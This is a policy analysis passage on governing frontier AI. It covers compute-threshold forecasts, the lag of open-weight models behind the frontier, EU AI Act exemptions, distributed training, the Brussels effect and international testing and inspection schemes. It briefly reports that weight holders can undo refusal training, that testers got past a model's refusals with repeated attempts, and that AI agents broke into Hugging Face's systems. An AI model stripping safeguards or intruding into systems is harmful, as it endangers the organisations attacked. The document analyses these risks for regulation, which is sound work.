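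| Forecast | Threshold | By the end of | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | 2026 | 77 | – |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | 2026 | 24 | – |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2026 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2029 | 235 | 61–528 |

The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, although Kumar and Manning give a 90% interval and Epoch AI's ranges come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario for investment and the number of models. Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one. A regulator that treated every modified version as a new model would have many more to oversee.

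The forecasts are hard to check against today's total. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 77 models would be right only if developers had added 44 to Epoch AI's 33 in about 18 months, twice the pace since GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that might have been above the threshold, and its list ends too early to include GPT-5, Grok 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI has no estimate of training compute for most closed models released in 2026.

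The AI Office should know more than outsiders do, because developers have to notify it of systemic-risk models. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, which would show outsiders how many the office has to supervise.

Regulators could keep the number of covered models manageable by raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The drawback is that a model doesn't become harmless when developers build bigger ones. If it can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers this year, it can probably do so next year, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

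### How capabilities spread

Economists call the spread of a new technology from its first users to everyone else "diffusion". In frontier AI, other developers reproduce what the first developer has shown to be possible. Once one of them publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, anyone with the hardware can use it. A rule that binds only the first developer therefore controls access to the ability for a limited time.

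Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient because the open-weight model needs only a 5% chance of being better than the older leader. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

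Open-weight models may trail the leading companies' best models by more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests that developers can't prepare for, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their best models.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

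AISI puts less weight on the network exercises because it has only a few of them. It also warns that the results don't show whether open-weight models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

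In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with the newer GLM-5.3 in the lead. The methods differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's tests, but the estimates agree that the delay is a matter of months.

### Why a recall fails, and whom the EU exempts

An order to withdraw an open-weight model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Even a cooperative developer can't monitor the use of those copies, block a user or fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak.

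Safeguards built into a model's weights offer little protection. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals with only a few more attempts.

Publishing weights also has benefits, including for safety. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt much faster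 than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

The EU tries to keep these benefits by exempting some open-weight models from part of the AI Act. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude, for example, licences that forbid commercial use. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documents for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, since much of that information is already public. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

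The exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk, but the Act presumes such a risk only above 10^25 operations, and several of the best open-weight models are below that. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 4.4 × 10^24 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the threshold at 2.1 × 10^25, although Kimi K2.5, from 2026, is far more capable. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, close to GPT-5's 150.

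The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and these criteria would fit a model that is good at cyberattacks. But if the weights are already public, the stricter duties that follow designation can improve only the developer's next model.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less. Criminal law still covers crimes committed with an altered model, so in practice the police may deal with these models more often than the AI Office does.

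The United States does even less in this area. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

### A capability that appears in January

Suppose a closed model released in January 2027 is the first that can break into a well-defended company network without help. If open-weight models continue to lag behind closed ones by as much as they have recently, an open-weight model could do the same between May and August.

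Suppose also that a parliament passes a law on such models that same January. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, almost 25 months after publication. At that pace, enforcement of the new law would begin in February 2029, when the open-weight model would have been available for at least 18 months. Developers of models already on the market might have even longer, as the AI Act gave such developers a transitional period until August 2027.

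California moved faster with SB 53, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it. At that pace, the new law would apply in April 2027, just before the first open-weight copy appears. But this estimate leaves out the time spent writing the law. In the EU, more than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the final AI Act. SB 53 also doesn't allow California to stop a release.

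A government that wants to control the release of an open-weight model needs the power to do so before anyone has built the model. Even with that power, it has only months to act, and the company about to publish the weights may be in another country.

Governments without that power can still use the delay. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. A central bank that can't influence Z.ai can order its own banks to install security updates before August. The delay helps more against cyberattacks than against dangers that no update can fix, such as help with making a biological weapon.

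### Training spread over many sites

Regulators would lose one of their main advantages if developers could train frontier models on small groups of chips scattered around the world. Training this way is difficult because the chips in a training cluster exchange results after every step over connections much faster than the internet. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more before merging the copies, so the sites exchange far less data.

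The American start-up Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 this way in 2024, using machines on three continents. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a similar project from early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. The second project was about eight times larger than the first, but the largest ordinary training runs have been growing more than fourfold a year, so these two examples don't show that the gap is closing.

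If projects like these did approach the frontier, a regulator would have to decide who the developer was. Covenant-72B's participants joined over the internet without needing approval. A letter to the organisers might stop the software updates, but the participants would keep their chips and their copies of the model.

Large companies already spread training over several sites at a much greater scale. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across more than one data centre in 2023, using an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations according to Epoch AI, five times the EU's threshold. Google owned the sites and had records of the whole run, so an official with the right powers could have asked for them. A rule based on the number of chips in a single building might not have covered that run, but the EU and California count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they take place.

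## How rules spread and how states co-operate

A strict rule in one large market can change a frontier model for users everywhere, but only if the developer chooses to follow it in every market. The developer could instead make a separate version or prepare separate paperwork for that market, withhold the model there, or move its business to another country.

### A developer's four choices

When the EU's GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide, including the rights to see and delete the data the company held about them.

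When OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy in April 2023, it asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. As far as outsiders could tell, Italians were still using the same model as everyone else.

In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people living in the EU, and companies based there, from using its larger versions, which could interpret images. Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation, and its main concern seems to have been data protection law rather than the AI Act. The weights were public, so the exclusion could stop only people who respected the licence.

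No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its head office because of an AI safety law, despite fears that such rules would drive companies away. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but he blamed a state law about transgender pupils. Manus moved from China to Singapore, probably because of tensions between China and the United States, and China still undid the company's sale to Meta.

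Moving its head office also wouldn't free a developer from a market state's rules, which apply no matter where that office is. The developer could escape only the rules of its old home state, and it might lose researchers who didn't want to move.

Comparing costs and profits helps to predict what a developer will do. Let K be the cost of meeting the rule, L the profit the developer loses by following the rule where no law requires it, S the cost of a separate version, and E the profit it earns in the strict market. In the invented example below, K is $20 million, L is $30 million and E is $500 million.

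| Choice | Cost | If S is $100 million | If S is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | K + L | $50 million | $50 million |
| Make a separate version | K + S | $120 million | $22 million |
| Withhold the model | E | $500 million | $500 million |

If a developer would have to train a separate model for a market with stricter rules, it does better to follow those rules everywhere. If it only has to write separate documents, it does better to comply just in that market. Withholding the model from the market makes sense only when the market is small or compliance is very expensive. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that mid-sized companies facing different rules in the EU, China and South Korea must either limit where they operate or accept a costly risk of breaking the rules.

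### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies choose to follow the rules outside the EU, and de jure when other governments copy them into law.

Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted both kinds of effect for parts of the Act, with a de facto effect particularly likely at large American companies whose AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected a more limited effect, and noted that EU lawmakers had cited the prospect of global influence as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

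Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws modelled on the EU's approach but may lack the means to enforce them. It found similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's had not passed by the summer of 2026.

The de facto effect can occur without action by other parliaments. Bradford sets out five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a willingness to make strict ones, targets that can't easily move away, and products that companies can't easily vary from market to market.

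In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) points to the EU's large market, including its 450 million consumers and public purchasing budgets. But a developer short of chips would lose less by leaving the EU than its European sales suggest, because it could use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere.

The EU has not yet shown that it can enforce its rules on frontier developers, since the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares (2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

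The EU clearly has strict rules, but the strictest rule spreads easily only when complying with it also meets other countries' requirements. A car that meets the toughest limit on exhaust fumes also meets weaker ones. China, however, requires chatbots to refuse political questions that people elsewhere may expect them to answer, so no single version of a chatbot can suit every government. Völkerrechtsblog describes the Chinese and South Korean systems as distinct paradigms rather than extra layers on top of the EU's. That seems right for China, but less so for South Korea, whose main duties on developers resemble the EU's and cover fewer models.

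Consumers are a good target for regulation because they stay in Europe wherever the developer goes. Training and internal use are easier to move beyond the reach of the EU's market rules.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that people now treat the Brussels effect, Bradford's description of how rules spread, as a claim that European values deserve to prevail. A company in Brazil may follow an EU rule because doing so is cheap, without anyone having asked Brazilians whether they want the rule.

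*Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that the Act fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under this approach, an authority sets broad goals, lets the people closest to the problem try different methods, compares the results and revises the rules. Other countries could then learn from Europe's results without adopting its standards.

### Whether a model can differ from market to market

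The fifth condition, that companies can't easily vary the product, is the most disputed for frontier AI, and Schwab and colleagues summarise the two sides. Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is easier to vary between markets than data protection was. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. The extra cost is low because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

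Iradukunda, of the ILINA Program, argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. She expected the code to become the global baseline for companies that sign it, because customising a model for each market is expensive.

The code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter applies to nearly all general-purpose models and comes with a standard form for documenting them, according to interface, a European think tank. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

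Whether a developer can confine a measure to Europe depends on the measure.

| Measure | Can the developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief could steal the same file from any data centre that holds it |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by training and maintaining a second version |
| Filtering requests and answers with separate software | Yes, by customer or location |
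| Testing for dangerous abilities | The results apply to the same model everywhere, but the developer can choose who sees them |
| Documenting the model and reporting incidents | Yes |

Iradukunda is therefore right about security and training, and Christoph is right about documents. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models, which narrows their disagreement. He accepts that EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, and thinks those rules could shape developers' practice if the EU specifies them early enough. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, also thinks that developing a wholly separate AI product for one market is infeasible.

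Filters are the hardest case. OpenAI has a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity, which suggests that developers can give customers different safeguards without training a new model from scratch. But when the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company switched off two models for everyone. A developer usually knows which country a customer pays from but may not know a user's nationality.

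If the developer keeps its documents in Europe, people in Kenya may benefit from a safer model while their government learns nothing about how the developer tested it. Iradukunda suggests that such governments record serious incidents, classify them by the code's categories of harm, and share the records with the AI Office, which could use its powers to question the developer. She warns that the partner with more resources would tend to set the agenda.

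### Who signed the Code of Practice

By July 2026 most of the leading American developers had signed the code, but Meta still had not. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

xAI thus accepted the chapter that reaches furthest into the model and rejected the two on documentation and copyright. This would be surprising if the safety measures were a heavy new burden. But leading developers had already promised many of them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Z.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The code may therefore have written down what developers were already doing or planning as much as it changed their behaviour.

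California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it still harder to credit the EU for them. A safeguard that a developer added because of the code and kept for customers outside Europe would be better evidence of a Brussels effect than a signature on the code. No clear example is publicly known.

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that developers have other ways to show they comply with the AI Act, so Meta can refuse to sign the code and stay in the European market. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Chinese companies develop many of the best open-weight models, so the code would be a weak baseline for such models even if Iradukunda is right about signatories.

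### Leicht's case for governing use instead

Leicht argues that states without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build their models. He has few objections to the Code of Practice itself, and calls its safety chapter a very effective tool. But he says a developer can ask the US government for help as soon as a European rule becomes a real burden.

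Soares thinks rules like the GDPR succeeded because few politicians were paying attention. Officials could agree on the details quietly, and companies had built their systems around the law before opposition grew. AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches closely when foreigners regulate its companies. Soares gives a recent example from another area of law: when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

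Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of regulation can present safety rules as a European import, and governments elsewhere lose interest in safety advocates who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He wants those advocates to work on defences against criminals who use AI, and on the economic danger to countries whose workers lose income to foreign AI companies that those countries can't easily tax.

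*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the related economic argument that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Reed, Leicht goes further and proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is about as much as Anthropic alone has committed to future computing and infrastructure. If the plan worked, the allies would become home states and could regulate a frontier developer during training.

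Schwab and colleagues reply that governments have mostly made the change Leicht recommends. Most of the rules they found already concern how banks, platforms and public bodies use AI. They also see useful steps that don't require US agreement. A country with an AI institute could give an authority the power to act on the institute's findings, and several large economies could ask for the same evidence when they buy AI systems.

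If Leicht thinks most governments are trying to control frontier training, this reply shows that he is wrong, but it doesn't show that rules on use are enough. Schwab and colleagues themselves note that a developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and that people may then generate them wherever the model is available. A country can punish people who generate these images, but it can't choose the developer's training data or safety tuning.

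Leicht's prediction about enforcement hasn't had a proper test. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their July incidents, which is more than his argument might suggest, but it hasn't yet imposed anything that either company would ask Washington to stop.

### Shared testing by national institutes

Governments can pool their technical skills without agreeing on any rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain is co-ordinating the network in 2026 and, according to Christoph, has promised to produce best-practice guidance this year.

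In a joint test, several institutes run the same questions on the same model and compare their results. The network's first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the institutes could run themselves because its weights were public.

An institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer co-operates, voluntarily or because a law compels it. Most of the network therefore relies on American companies to volunteer and on the US government not to object. China isn't a member. The institutes can test Chinese models once their weights are public, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, but earlier testing would need Chinese co-operation.

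A shared test may also change nothing, because most of the institutes have no power to act on the results.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's inspection in place of its own. The EU and the United States do this for drug factories, so European inspectors don't need to repeat a visit American inspectors have already made. For frontier AI, a Canadian regulator might accept a test report that a developer prepared for EU regulators.

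This requires comparable tests. Two institutes can reach opposite conclusions about a model because one was better at drawing out a dangerous ability. Christoph proposes a standard summary that lists the version tested, the testers' access, their methods for drawing out abilities, the statistical tests and the dangers covered. A regulator in Tokyo could use it to decide whether the evidence was good enough under Japanese rules. He warns that if the AI Office accepts reports in any form, a developer may end up preparing a different package for each country.

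A common summary is much easier to agree on than full mutual recognition, which existing certificates don't provide. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that neither certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 nor alignment with the American government's voluntary risk framework counts as conformity with the AI Act. Under Article 40, only European harmonised standards will create a presumption that a company complies, and the EU hasn't finished adopting them.

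The United States would need a legal testing regime whose results other countries could accept in order to gain full recognition. The audits in the proposed FRONTIER Act might provide one, whereas the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. China already requires tests of public chatbots, but it would need to add tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and let foreign regulators check its methods. Neither country would need to change its rules on political speech.

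### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. Member states would refuse imports from countries that failed, including goods made using those countries' AI. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to those countries.

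Aviation already works partly this way. If the United States finds that another country's aviation authority doesn't meet international safety standards, that country's airlines can't start new services to American airports. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government to meet the standards.

Certification would suit frontier AI, where a developer's home state has most of the power. The certifying organisation wouldn't have to inspect every developer, and no foreign official would have to enforce a fine in California. A trade ban would also cost American and Chinese companies far more than most fines.

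If the United States did not pass or refused to take part, members would have to give up American models and products made with them. They would be left with Chinese models, if China had passed, or much less capable ones. Members would be unlikely to accept this over a missing safety test, and the United States would have strong grounds to retaliate.

The plan therefore needs the United States to join or at least accept the organisation's standards. If it did, its allies could credibly threaten to exclude uncertified Chinese products, and China would have to choose between certification and losing those markets. If only China joined, the risk of losing access to its market would put some pressure on American companies, but many already sell few AI services there. Even if both joined, enforcement would be harder than it is for goods such as chips, which customs officers can stop at the border,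 because officials can't easily tell whether a German advertising agency used an uncertified model to design a poster.

### An inspection agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would first evaluate frontier models and build on the network of national institutes. It would later monitor whether governments enforced agreed safeguards, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres.

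Belfield would back the agency with an agreement on chips. Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would check at random that chips were where their owners claimed. Data centres could send usage reports that leave out customers' identities. An auditor might also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, since a slow reply could mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run.

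The concentrated supply chain for AI chips would help states co-operate. Belfield notes that many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Nuclear inspections are a less encouraging precedent for overseeing the leading powers. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily and at sites they choose. An AI agency that treated the United States and China that way would miss most frontier training.

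Both governments would therefore have to let foreign inspectors into their largest data centres and give them enough information to detect a hidden training run. China would benefit if certification gave it access to better chips. The United States would then have to sell China those chips, which conflicts with its present aim of staying ahead. The incentive would work best on countries that want to import chips but have no frontier developer, where inspectors would have the least to find.

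Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on very large training runs. A shift to smaller clusters or to more computing at inference would make inspections less useful. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models after training. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to cheat. Ansari still thinks international agreements could help by creating shared certification bodies that no country could build alone.

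Some of the foundations Belfield described in 2024 are also gone. At the time, a US executive order required developers to report large training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield expected these institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Where talks stand

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them an AI dialogue. The channel could help if an agent trained in one country attacked a hospital in the other, but it doesn't commit either government to test models or admit inspectors.

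The EU wants a global agreement on AI and has renewed its efforts since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to recur.

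Leicht would expect little from this, since he doubts that even a Democratic administration would want Europeans to regulate American AI companies. The new Congress also can't make an international agreement by itself, because the president conducts negotiations. It could hold hearings or try to pass a testing law that other countries might later recognise.

A serious accident might make governments more willing to co-operate. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wilkinson and others that concludes meaningful co-ordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The July incidents crossed borders and prompted inquiries on several continents, but they haven't yet led to a treaty.

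Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the groups behind the November open letter to EU leaders want the EU to support it. The name suggests a comparison with the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. That board monitors risks and recommends rules to its members, including the United States and China, but its recommendations have no legal force. A board for AI with the same powers could start work without a treaty, and both countries might join because membership would require little of them. It could compare incidents and warn governments about a dangerous model, but it couldn't enter a data centre or stop a release.
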